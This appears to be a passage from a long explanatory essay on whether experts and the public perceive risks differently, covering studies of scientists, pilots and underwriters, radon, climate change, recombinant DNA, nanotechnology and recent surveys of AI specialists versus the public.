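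Even a perfect measure of perceived risk would not show that people are protecting their identity. Hierarchical individualists might judge risks as they do simply because they get their information from people who share their values. To separate these explanations, an experiment could give people the same evidence about a hazard but vary whether the proposed remedy threatens their group. If people are protecting their identity, they should find the evidence less convincing when the remedy is threatening.

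### Men and women scientists

Some researchers have suggested that women see more risk in technology because society discourages them from studying science. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), by Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, is a good test of this because everyone surveyed had scientific training. Like the research on employers and nuclear waste, it surveyed scientists in Colorado and New Mexico.

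Female scientists saw substantially more risk in nuclear technologies than male scientists. Neither their level of training nor their attitudes to nature and technology explained the difference. Gender and field had separate effects that added together, so women in the life sciences tended to see the most nuclear risk and men in the physical sciences the least.

The difference also appeared outside nuclear technology, among the British toxicologists. John Graham, then director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Bennett that researchers there had found it among scientists for several hazards. Most scientists are white men, as Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* points out, so a typical expert panel might give lower risk ratings than the public partly because of who is on it.

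These studies show that scientific training does not remove the gender difference, but training may still reduce it. To find out, researchers would need to ask scientists and the public the same questions and compare the gap between men and women in each group.

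## Is the gap due to expertise, and are experts more accurate?

Experts know more than the public, but they are also more often men, have more education, and in many cases chose to work in the field they are judging. Any of these differences could lower their risk ratings, so a gap between the two groups doesn't show that expertise caused it. The few studies that control for such differences suggest that experts still see less risk in their own field. It is much less certain whether experts are also more accurate, because very few studies have tested this.

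### The 2001 review

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, examined the nine studies that had by then compared experts with the public. They concluded that there was "little empirical evidence" that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately.

The first conclusion is odd if taken literally, because seven of the nine studies did report substantial differences. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, identify the two exceptions. In one, managers responsible for preventing losses in North Sea oil and gas production saw the hazards there much as lay people did. In the other, undergraduates and professional analysts gave similar ratings of the political riskiness of various countries. The main criticism of the other seven studies is that they could not show where the differences came from.

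One problem with the 30-hazard study was that its small, mixed panel of experts rated everything from nuclear power to mountain climbing and spray cans, and nobody is a specialist in all of these.

Wright and colleagues suspect that this partly explains an inconsistency between studies. The 15 experts rated 26 of the 30 hazards higher than each lay group did, whereas experts in later studies usually gave lower ratings. But the ratings in the earlier study were only relative, so the higher numbers mean that the experts spread their ratings more widely, not that they saw more danger overall.

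A second problem was that none of the nine studies tried to match the two groups on sex, age, education, culture or social position. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, note that some of the published papers gave few or no demographic details. They also cite a later Dutch study of the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, in which 93% of the computer experts were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the lay participants. The experts were also ten years younger on average.

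However, matching the expert panel to the public would have made it unrepresentative of computer experts, most of whom at the time were young, highly educated men.

### How a panel's make-up can create a gap

White men in the United States rate most risks lower than other people do, and they are overrepresented on many expert panels. An example with invented numbers shows what this can do to a comparison. Suppose that white men rate a hazard at 40 out of 100 and everyone else rates it at 55, whether or not they are experts. White men make up 85% of the expert panel and 35% of the public. The averages are then

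$$\text{experts: } 0.85 \times 40 + 0.15 \times 55 = 42.25$$

$$\text{public: } 0.35 \times 40 + 0.65 \times 55 = 49.75$$

The experts' average is 7.5 points lower, even though expertise has no effect. The gap would disappear if researchers compared white male experts only with other white men.

The size of such a gap is the difference in the share of white men (50 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in ratings (15 points). Even if the panel were all white men and the public included none, the gap in this example could not exceed 15 points. If a survey found a gap of 20 points, at least 5 would need another explanation. The same reasoning can be used as a rough check on real surveys.

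### What remains after allowing for these differences

In Sweden, Sjöberg reported that sex and age could not explain the large differences between gene-technology experts and the public. The experts' average rating for the risk of GM food was 2.29 points lower than the public's on a scale from 0 to 7. Men made up 69% of the experts and 49% of the public, a difference of about 20 percentage points. For sex alone to create the gap, men and women would have to differ by

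$$\frac{2.29}{0.197} \approx 11.6 \text{ points},$$

which is more than the length of the scale. If they differed by half a point, sex would account for only about 0.1 of the 2.29 points. Education is also an unlikely explanation for the gap, since it had almost no relationship with perceived risk in the public sample.

Sjöberg also compared male experts with other men and female experts with other women, and found no significant differences in how they rated risks other than GM food. The experts were also as pessimistic as the public about the state of the global environment. If the gap arose because the experts on the panel tended to see little risk in anything, it should have appeared for many hazards. But only about 15 of the experts were women, so the comparison among women could easily have missed moderate differences.

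A 2004 Canadian survey covered a wider range of hazards. In it, 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists rated 30 health hazards from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk) (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012, *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada*). The experts' average rating was 2.68, compared with 3.02 for the public. Two-thirds of the experts were men, but male experts averaged 2.67 and female experts 2.71, so a panel with equal numbers of men and women would have had almost the same average. Differences in age and education could still have contributed to the gap.

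The experts rated some hazards higher than the public did: smoking, obesity, physical inactivity, poverty and natural health products. The panel's make-up does not easily explain this. White men in the American surveys gave lower ratings than other respondents to almost every hazard, including smoking, so a panel with too many men should have rated smoking lower than the public did.

The two professions also disagreed with each other, as the table of average ratings shows.

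| Hazard | Physicians | Toxicologists |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 1.27 | 1.51 |
| Medical X-rays | 1.66 | 1.95 |
| Blood transfusions | 1.90 | 2.24 |
| Genetically modified food | 1.79 | 1.41 |
| Pesticides | 2.58 | 2.14 |

Physicians saw less risk in medical procedures, while toxicologists saw less in pesticides and modified food. If one profession had more members from a group that gives low ratings, its ratings would probably be lower for every hazard. The pattern suggests that something about the work affects the ratings, but that could be knowledge, familiarity or a feeling of responsibility for the hazard. Krewski and colleagues also sent the questionnaire to 1,500 physicians and only 5% replied, so the physician sample is weak.

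### A matched comparison of pilots

Thomson and colleagues designed their study of helicopter pilots to address Rowe and Wright's objections. They compared 36 experienced pilots, who had flown an average of 2,412 hours, with 28 trainees, who had flown an average of 55. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. The experienced pilots were still older, with an average age of about 34, compared with about 23 for the trainees.

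Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The pilots rated five of them significantly less risky and none significantly riskier. The table shows those five, followed by two of the most common incidents for comparison.

| Incident | Share of recorded incidents | Pilots' rating | Trainees' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric system failure | 0% | 29.6 | 49.8 |
| Lightning strike | 0% | 48.5 | 68.9 |
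| Birdstrike | 0% | 30.3 | 46.3 |
| Main rotor blade failure | 2.5% | 60.4 | 76.9 |
| Hydraulic system failure | 7.4% | 49.4 | 60.2 |
| Contact with wires, water or ground | 11.1% | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Power drop | 11.1% | 58.5 | 59.7 |

Across the five incidents, the pilots' average was about 17 points lower than the trainees'. Across the other eight, the two groups' averages were nearly identical, at about 69. The pilots therefore saw less risk mainly in things that rarely happen, not in flying generally.

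Thomson and colleagues suggest that training may have contributed to the difference. Instructors discuss rare causes of accidents about as much as common ones, so trainees may overestimate how often the rare ones happen.

This is the best evidence that a gap can remain between people of the same sex and educational background. But the trainees were future pilots, so we can't infer much from the study about how far pilots differ from the general public. Experience could also lower ratings by making pilots overconfident. When asked what they would do in five dangerous situations, such as having to decide whether to overload a rescue helicopter, people with more flying hours tended to choose the riskier action (correlation 0.42).

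Rowe and Wright correctly argued that the earlier studies could not separate expertise from the other differences between experts and the public, but this does not show that expertise has no effect. Controlling for education may also remove part of the effect of expertise, because people usually become toxicologists by spending years at university.

### Tests of accuracy

Before 2002, only the 30-hazard study had compared both groups' judgments of the size of risks with actual figures. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported the comparison in 1985. The table shows how closely each group's risk ratings followed annual deaths.

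| Group | Correlation with annual deaths |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 |
| Active Club | 0.56 |
| Students | 0.50 |

The number of deaths accounts for about 85% of the variance in the experts' risk ratings but 25% to 38% in the lay groups' ratings. The experts were not necessarily more accurate, because Slovic and colleagues asked for ratings of risk rather than estimates of deaths, and did not make it clear to the lay groups that death rates would be the standard. Lay people who counted possible disasters as part of risk could have lowered their group's correlation with the death figures without being wrong about how many people die.

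Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, avoided this problem by asking directly about frequencies. Their experts were life insurance underwriters, who assess how likely applicants are to die during a policy, and their lay group was university students. Both groups estimated two probabilities for a range of potentially lethal conditions and events. The marginal probability is the chance that a person will die from a condition, and the conditional probability is the chance that it will kill someone who has it. Rabies, for example, has a tiny marginal probability in most rich countries but a conditional probability close to 1 once symptoms appear.

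The underwriters performed only slightly better than the students. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order but overestimated both kinds of probability. In direct estimates, the students did no worse than the underwriters on either kind, even though the chief underwriter had said that estimating conditional probabilities was the essence of his daily work.

The underwriters had a clearer advantage over the students when they compared two events at a time. They gave significantly better estimates of how many times deadlier one event was than the other, though they were not significantly better at saying which was deadlier. Both groups underestimated these ratios. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one disease kills 100 times as many people as another, the students might say 10 times and the underwriters 20.

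The students may have been more accurate than a cross-section of the public would have been, since university students are likely to be comfortable with numbers. The test is also not evidence about experts in other fields, but it does show that people whose job is to assess risks can make the same errors as the public.

The pilots' risk ratings matched how often the incidents had happened better than the trainees' ratings did. The correlation between a person's ratings and frequency averaged 0.29 for pilots and −0.04 for trainees. Both figures are low, but frequency is only part of what the pilots meant by risk. Among equally common incidents, they gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone (an average correlation of 0.43).

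The record of incidents is also a rather rough standard. The published percentages fit a total of 81 incidents, so the figure for rotor blade failures, for instance, would represent only two cases. Incidents missing from such a short record can still happen.

These studies all tested judgments of how large or frequent a risk is. Experts can know much more than the public about other aspects of a risk, as toxicologists do about the effects of dose, without being good at estimating probabilities.

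### Learning from outcomes

In a 1994 review, Fergus Bolger and George Wright counted six studies in which experts had performed well and nine in which they had performed poorly. They argued that experts perform well only when two conditions are met. The task must resemble the experts' normal work, including the form in which they give their answers, and it must be possible to learn the task from experience. The second condition, which they called learnability, depends on good data and on finding out, reliably and soon enough, whether earlier judgments were right.

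Weather forecasting meets both conditions. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and she makes many such forecasts each year. If it rains on only half of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance, she can see that she is overestimating the chance of rain and adjust. For some kinds of weather, forecasters at the US National Weather Service have been more accurate than the statistical methods available to them.

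Seeing outcomes often is not enough to make people's judgments accurate if they have no reason to pay attention to those outcomes. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than lay people at judging how often particular hands occur.

Feedback can also mislead when a judgment affects the outcome. Wright and colleagues give the example of a busy waiter who neglects the customers he expects to tip badly, and then takes their poor tips as proof that he was right. Similarly, a safety inspector who orders a company to replace a valve will never learn whether the old one would have failed.

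Underwriting seems hard to learn in this sense. Companies judge junior underwriters by how closely they agree with senior ones, so a mistaken belief can pass from one generation to the next. If an underwriter accepts someone she should have refused, the applicant might not die until 20 years into a 25-year policy.

Wright and colleagues treat the weak results of the 2002 test as a sign that underwriting is not learnable. This reasoning risks being circular, because almost any poor performance by experts could be explained this way afterwards. The study of pilots is a better test of the theory. Thomson and colleagues gave reasons to think that pilots receive good feedback, and the pilots were more accurate than the trainees, as the theory predicted.

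### Rare catastrophes

Major accidents offer far less opportunity to learn. Suppose one expert believes that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, and another believes that it is 1 in 10,000. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the probability of such a record is

$$0.999^{30} \approx 0.970 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.9999^{30} \approx 0.997,$$

depending on who is right. The experts differ by a factor of ten, but an entire career has produced almost no evidence about which of them to believe. It would take more than 2,500 years without a catastrophe for the record to favour the second expert by ten to one. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same problem, whether they come from specialists or superforecasters.

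Bolger and Wright's theory implies that, in such cases, experts may be no more accurate than anyone else. Thomson and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that experts can learn a lot from a single rare event if someone investigates it thoroughly and publishes the causes. For example, after a Turkish army helicopter accident, a committee visits the site and sends every unit a report, which might attribute 70% of the blame to equipment, 15% to the pilot and 15% to maintenance. The chance of a fault such as hydraulic failure also stays fairly constant for years, unlike the chance of rain, so old evidence remains useful.

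This reply is convincing for accidents with causes that experts have seen before. A nuclear engineer can learn how often pumps and valves fail without seeing a meltdown, and can use those figures to estimate the chance that several fail together. But a reactor's safety analysis may contain a serious error, as Holdren warned, and years of data on pumps might not reveal it.

For a new hazard, even this indirect evidence may be missing. In the early 1990s, British experts had to judge how likely people were to become infected by eating beef from herds with "mad cow disease". According to Wright and colleagues, the experts predicted the later deaths poorly, and politicians at the time chose expert predictions that would reassure a frightened public.

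## When have specialists been more worried than the public?

Specialists worried more than the public, or worried first, about indoor radon, climate change, recombinant DNA and some effects of nanotechnology. Their concerns about radon and climate change proved well founded. The dangers biologists feared from recombinant DNA never appeared, and the concern about nanotechnology was largely that nobody had done the research. No single explanation fits all four cases.

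### Radon and the 1987 ranking

Radon seeps from the ground into buildings, and breathing it for many years can cause lung cancer. In the mid-1980s the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked roughly 75 of the agency's managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. Frederick Allen, who took part, described the exercise in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). The group ranked the problems separately by cancer risk, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials, but did not produce an overall ranking.

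According to *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure*, radon and workers' exposure to chemicals ranked highest for cancer among the 31 problems. They are often said to have ranked highest overall, for example by Bostrom in *Risk Perceptions*. But radon does little harm to ecosystems or materials, so its place in an overall ranking would have depended on how much weight health received.

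In Roper Organization polls from 1984–86, which covered 15 problems, chemical waste ranked first among the public's priorities and indoor air pollution tenth. The comparison with the EPA group's ranking is only rough, because the polls did not mention radon by name and the EPA group ranked radon separately from other indoor air pollution.

A poll from March 1990 did ask about radon. *Comparing perceptions of risk* compares its results with the problems that EPA's science advisers considered priorities. The table shows part of this comparison.

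| Problem | Americans who called it "very serious" | Priority for the science advisers? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | 66% | no |
| Oil spills | 60% | no |
| Pesticides | 52% | yes |
| Climate change | 48% | yes |
| Indoor air pollution | 22% | yes |
| Radon | 17% | yes |

The advisers did not answer the poll's question, so the table can't show how large the gap is. But it does show that few people worried about radon even when pollsters named it.

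Much of the disagreement in 1987 was probably about whether to count total harm or harm to the people most exposed. Suppose waste sites expose 100,000 people to a 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of cancer, and radon exposes 200 million people to a risk of 1 in 10,000. The waste sites would cause 100 cases and radon 20,000, even though a person near a waste site would face ten times the risk. The EPA group looked at national totals, so it ranked hazardous waste fairly low.

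In the Roper polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought there was toxic waste close enough to their homes to threaten their health. Many people were evidently worried about a danger to others rather than to themselves. EPA Journal also points out that it is easy to identify someone to blame for a waste site, but hard to do so for indoor pollution, which comes from familiar sources.

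The experts also had better information, but some of it was new to them. All of them were surprised by at least some of the findings, so polling the same 75 people before the exercise might have shown a smaller gap.

In 1990 the science advisers told EPA to concentrate on the problems where it could reduce risk the most. Bostrom notes that, if radon was the greatest of these, the government should have spent at least as much on it as on cleaning up hazardous waste. Others, including the physicist Philip Abelson, thought even the existing radon programme was too expensive. In *Radon Today*, Abelson wrote that it would have "great costs and produce trivial benefits", and objected to EPA's deliberately cautious reading of the evidence. Radon is now a recognised cause of lung cancer, so the experts were right about the hazard, but that doesn't settle whether the programme was worth the money.

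### Climate change

In the 1987 exercise, EPA's experts also put global warming among the problems with high ecological and welfare risks, but the public ranked the "greenhouse effect" last of the 15 problems in the Roper polls.

EPA Journal gave three reasons for the public's low ranking. The consequences were far in the future and outside ordinary experience, the causes were too diffuse to blame on anyone in particular, and most people had barely heard of the issue. Allen expected people to rank it much higher once they knew more, and wrote that concern already seemed to be rising.

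By March 1990, 48% of Americans called climate change very serious, which fits his prediction. But the two polls asked different questions, so they cannot show how much opinion changed.

These comparisons are also a poor guide to what climate scientists thought. The EPA group consisted of staff from across the agency, and the agency's science advisers dealt with subjects from pesticides to drinking water. The polls are more than 35 years old, and climate change is now one of the most familiar environmental issues. The comparisons are good evidence that environmental experts took warming seriously before most of the public did, but they don't show that a gap of the same size exists today.

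The world has warmed considerably since then, so the experts were right to rank the problem high.

### Recombinant DNA

The scientists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were developing the technique themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. One of them, the biochemist Paul Berg, planned to work with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg agreed to wait because he could not be certain his staff were safe.

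In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were few experimental data.

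Scientists universally observed the pause, although many objected to it. In February 1975 about 150 of them met lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and concluded that the research should resume under strict rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976 matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit.

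The guidelines also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria. At the second of three levels of biological containment, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. If someone spilled 10 billion of them, that would leave

$$10^{10} \times 10^{-8} = 100$$

survivors. At the third level, researchers also had to test the bacteria by feeding them to animals.

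The guidelines allowed for changes as scientists gained experience, and within a few years that experience indicated that the dangers were minimal. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If 300 million similar, independent experiments caused no harm, the chance of harm in each one is unlikely to be above

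$$\frac{3}{300{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

(The 3 comes from a standard rule for setting a 95% upper limit when an event has never occurred.) The real experiments varied, and researchers took precautions with the most worrying ones. The record is therefore strong evidence that the work was safe as scientists practised it, but weaker evidence that every precaution was unnecessary.

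Nobody measured this gap by asking biologists and the public the same questions. It is included here on historical grounds, because researchers gave the first warning and public fear followed, encouraged by novels such as *The Andromeda Strain*. Biologists also disagreed among themselves. Some thought lifting the pause was a blunder, while others saw no risk at all, and Berg later wrote that the second group had been right. According to the magazine *Distillations*, he said in March 1977 that he didn't know whether he would make the same decision again.

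### Two surveys of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Two surveys published in 2007 seem to have conflicting results on whether experts or the public worry more about it.

Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, found that nanotechnology scientists and engineers were more concerned than the public about pollution and new health problems. The public was more concerned about the other five possible harms in the survey: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. The researchers put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 scientists and engineers. They chose the scientists from about 1,000 of the most cited authors in the field, and about 40% of those they contacted replied.

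The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that just over 30% of scientists were concerned about nanotechnology's effects on health, compared with 20% of the public. For pollution, the figures were 20% of scientists and 15% of the public. Most scientists did not express concern about either. Sampling error could account for a difference of about 5 points in samples of this size, so the health result is much more reliable than the pollution result.

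For *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (2007), Siegrist, Keller and colleagues asked 375 lay people and 46 experts in Switzerland to rate 20 uses of nanotechnology, such as sunscreen, food packaging and ammunition. The lay people saw more risk than the experts. Siegrist told Nanowerk that this was true both overall and in every category of use (*Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology*, 2007).

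One survey asked about nanotechnology in general, while the Swiss survey asked about particular uses. A scientist can agree that nanotechnology may cause new health problems and still think that a particular sunscreen carries little risk. The Swiss ratings also correlated strongly across uses, because some people rated nearly every use favourably and others rated nearly every use unfavourably. These ratings may therefore reflect a general attitude to nanotechnology more than beliefs about specific harms.

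An overall average can also hide the harms that worry scientists more. In the American survey, scientists were about 10 points more concerned about health and 5 points more concerned about pollution. They were about 5 points less concerned about self-replicating robots, going by figures in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). Suppose they were also 10 points less concerned about each of the other four harms. The average difference would be

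$$\frac{10 + 5 - 5 - 40}{7} \approx -4.3 \text{ points},$$

which makes the scientists the less worried group overall.

The Swiss participants also knew more about the subject by the time they answered. Scholz and Siegrist (2008) explain in *Low Risks, High Public Concern* that few people had heard much about nanotechnology, so the researchers told participants about possible risks and benefits before asking for ratings. Many Americans in the telephone survey had probably never thought about nanoparticles and health. Telling them about the possible harms might have raised their concern above the scientists'.

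The surveys may still partly conflict, because several of the Swiss scenarios involved food or medicine and the experts gave those lower ratings too. If so, the American survey is better evidence of what specialists think, since the Swiss one had only 46 experts, whom Scheufele and colleagues describe as a convenience sample.

Dietram Scheufele summarised the scientists' position as "we don't know. The research hasn't been done." When Siegrist's team questioned companies that made or used nanomaterials, 65% said they did no risk assessments of them. This gap in knowledge could be real even if later research finds that most nanomaterials are harmless. Regulators still lacked much of the data they needed seven years later, when Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Scientists versus Regulators*.

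### What the cases share

The table shows how well four possible explanations fit the cases.

| Explanation | Radon | Climate change | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is natural or familiar | yes | partly | no | no |
| The harm is delayed | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| The public has hardly heard of it | doubtful | in the 1980s | yes, before 1974 | yes |
| The specialists study the harm and do not build the product | yes | yes | no | mostly no |

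People seem to worry less than experts about some natural hazards. James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis gave hurricanes and avian flu as examples in a talk for the European Commission. But neither naturalness nor familiarity can explain specialists' alarm over recombinant DNA or nanotechnology, which were new and man-made. Familiarity only partly explains the case of climate change, because weather and burning fuel are familiar, but the idea that burning fuel could dangerously change the weather was not.

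The explanation that harm is delayed fits radon and climate change well. It fits recombinant DNA less well, because biologists feared some infections that could have spread quickly, although they also worried about cancer. A delay also doesn't reliably make the public less worried than experts. Nuclear waste can cause harm thousands of years from now, yet in most surveys the public sees more risk in it than experts do.

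Lack of public awareness explains the gap better for the two new technologies, and for climate change in the 1980s, than for radon. EPA was already trying to warn people about radon in 1987, so many had probably heard of it by 1990, when only 17% called it very serious. EPA's experts also ranked consumer products and chemicals at work relatively high, and both were familiar to the public.

A 2010 survey by Beaudrie and colleagues of 404 nanotechnology experts in the United States and Canada gives some support to the last explanation. The table compares three groups' answers about the technology's risks and benefits.

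| Group | Benefits greatly outweigh risks | Don't know | Men in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials | 61% | 11% | 89% |
| Health and safety scientists | 44% | 16% | 60% |
| Regulators | 28% | 23% | 65% |

Those who developed the materials were the most favourable. Without the "don't know" answers, the shares are about 69%, 52% and 36%, so greater uncertainty among regulators doesn't explain the pattern. The difference between regulators and health and safety scientists was not statistically significant on this question. The makeup of the groups may explain some of the pattern, because most developers were male physical scientists, and in the research on nuclear waste both men and physical scientists saw less risk than their colleagues did.

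But this explanation fails for recombinant DNA, where the people who called for a pause were inventing the technique. It also fits the American nanotechnology survey poorly, because Scheufele's team sampled highly cited nanotechnology authors in general. If developers are the least worried specialists, a survey of nanotoxicologists would probably have shown a wider gap with the public on health. Studying harm also does not always make specialists more worried than the public, since toxicologists study the harm that chemicals do and see less risk in them than the public does.

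Another possibility is that the public had no clear picture of the danger. Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009), in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, concluded that people saw little risk in nanotechnology because they lacked vivid, frightening images of what might go wrong. The same could be true of radon, which is invisible and has no smell, and of warming, which was hard to imagine in 1987. Hammitt describes a similar theory by Howard Margolis, in which people's reactions depend on whether they notice the danger and the benefits. Someone who notices only the benefits sees no reason for caution, and someone who notices neither is indifferent.

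This explanation fits the four cases better than the others, but it is harder to test. If the only evidence that a danger is salient is that people worry about it, the theory restates the gap between specialists and the public without explaining it. Researchers would need to measure what people picture separately from how much risk they see.

Recombinant DNA at least fits the theory's prediction about what happens once people can picture a danger. The public had little reason to think about gene splicing until scientists warned that bacteria might escape, and fiction had already shown many people what a laboratory plague might look like. Biologists became less worried over the next few years as the experiments proved safe. By the time researchers surveyed opinion on genetically modified food, the public was the more worried group.

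## Are AI specialists less worried than the general public?

AI specialists are much more positive about AI than the public, and far fewer say it worries them more than it excites them. The gap is narrower when researchers ask about particular dangers, and specialists are about as worried as the public about false information and biased decisions. So far this looks more like the pattern for nuclear power and chemicals than the reverse, although most of these surveys cover AI's effects on everyday life rather than catastrophes.

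### The Pew surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It reports two Pew Research Center surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 US adults in August and one of 1,013 AI specialists between August and October. The specialists were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024.

| Answer | Specialists | Public |
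|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
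| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| More concerned that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The question about excitement and concern measures the balance between the two, so it is a poor measure of perceived risk. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also to put millions out of work could say that she is more excited than concerned. The 36-point gap on "more concerned" may therefore reflect differences in perceived benefits as much as in perceived risks. Specialists do get more out of the technology. Pew Research Center found that 98% of them had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and that 61% of specialist users called chatbots very or extremely helpful, compared with 33% of other users.

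The questions about particular harms are closer to perceived risk, and their results are mixed. The gap between specialists and the public was wide for job losses and human connection, but the two groups were similarly concerned about bias and inaccurate information. Only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to be good for elections. The public was more worried than specialists about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, though at least 60% of specialists were highly concerned about each.

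Specialists weren't more optimistic than the public about every job. For truck drivers, 62% of specialists expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The specialists may have had self-driving vehicles in mind.

Specialists were enthusiastic about AI but evidently still wanted more regulation of it. Their views of the institutions in charge were also similar to the public's. Among specialists, 55% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public.

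### What an unweighted sample can support

Pollsters usually weight their results to match the population. If women are half of the population but only 40% of the respondents, each woman's answer counts for a little more and each man's for a little less. Pew did this for the public, but there is no census of AI specialists to weight against, so each specialist's answer counted equally. As McClain and colleagues point out, the specialists' results represent only those who replied.

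Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people and received 1,013 responses, about 13%. The published margin of error of 3.1 percentage points covers only chance variation, not the possibility that enthusiasts were more likely to reply.

Some rough calculations show which findings are safe anyway. Among the specialists, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of respondents were men. If the true share of men in the field were 60%, the result would be

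$$0.6 \times 63 + 0.4 \times 36 \approx 52\%,$$

and if it were 90%, the result would be about 60%. Both are far above the public's 17%.

Nonresponse could bias the results more, but the bias would have to be extreme to remove the gap. For the true figure among everyone Pew emailed to be 17%, only about 11% of those who didn't reply could have been positive, compared with 56% of those who did, which is hard to believe. But a slightly different set of replies could easily reverse the 4-point difference on inaccurate information. On that question, the survey supports the conclusion that specialists and the public are about equally worried, but not that specialists are more worried.

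Pew's list of conferences included NeurIPS, a large machine-learning research conference, and meetings on AI ethics, fairness, finance and government. The sample therefore mixes technology specialists with people who study AI's harms.

### Ratings of 71 scenarios

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues applied the psychometric approach to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each participant saw 15 and rated how likely each was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

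The public sample was 1,100 German adults. The researchers recruited the 119 academic experts through their own contacts, published email addresses and invitations forwarded by colleagues, and 77 of the experts were from Germany. "Expert" is a rather generous label, since only 57 of the 119 described themselves as an expert or a recognised authority. Most of the others said they were well informed.

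The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The AI experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, but still rated the scenarios slightly negative on average. The absolute numbers don't mean much because they depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote.

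Brauner and colleagues describe the differences as statistically significant but generally small. From their test statistic for risk (F = 26.7, with 1 and 1,217 degrees of freedom), the share of the variance in people's average ratings that goes with being an expert is

$$\frac{26.7}{26.7 + 1{,}217} \approx 0.02.$$

This 2% is low partly because only one participant in ten was an expert. It implies a moderate gap between the two groups, whose averages are about half a standard deviation apart, but their ratings overlap a lot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, roughly 69% of the public saw more risk than the average expert did, and 31% saw less.

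Gender is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between experts and the public. Men made up 78% of the experts and 48% of the public, so men and women would have to differ by about 50 points to produce it. The experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51, and the published comparison doesn't adjust for age.

The averages conceal differences in both directions. On 17 of the 71 scenarios the experts gave the higher risk rating.

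| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| writes news independently | 81 | 56 | 70 | 50 |
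| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

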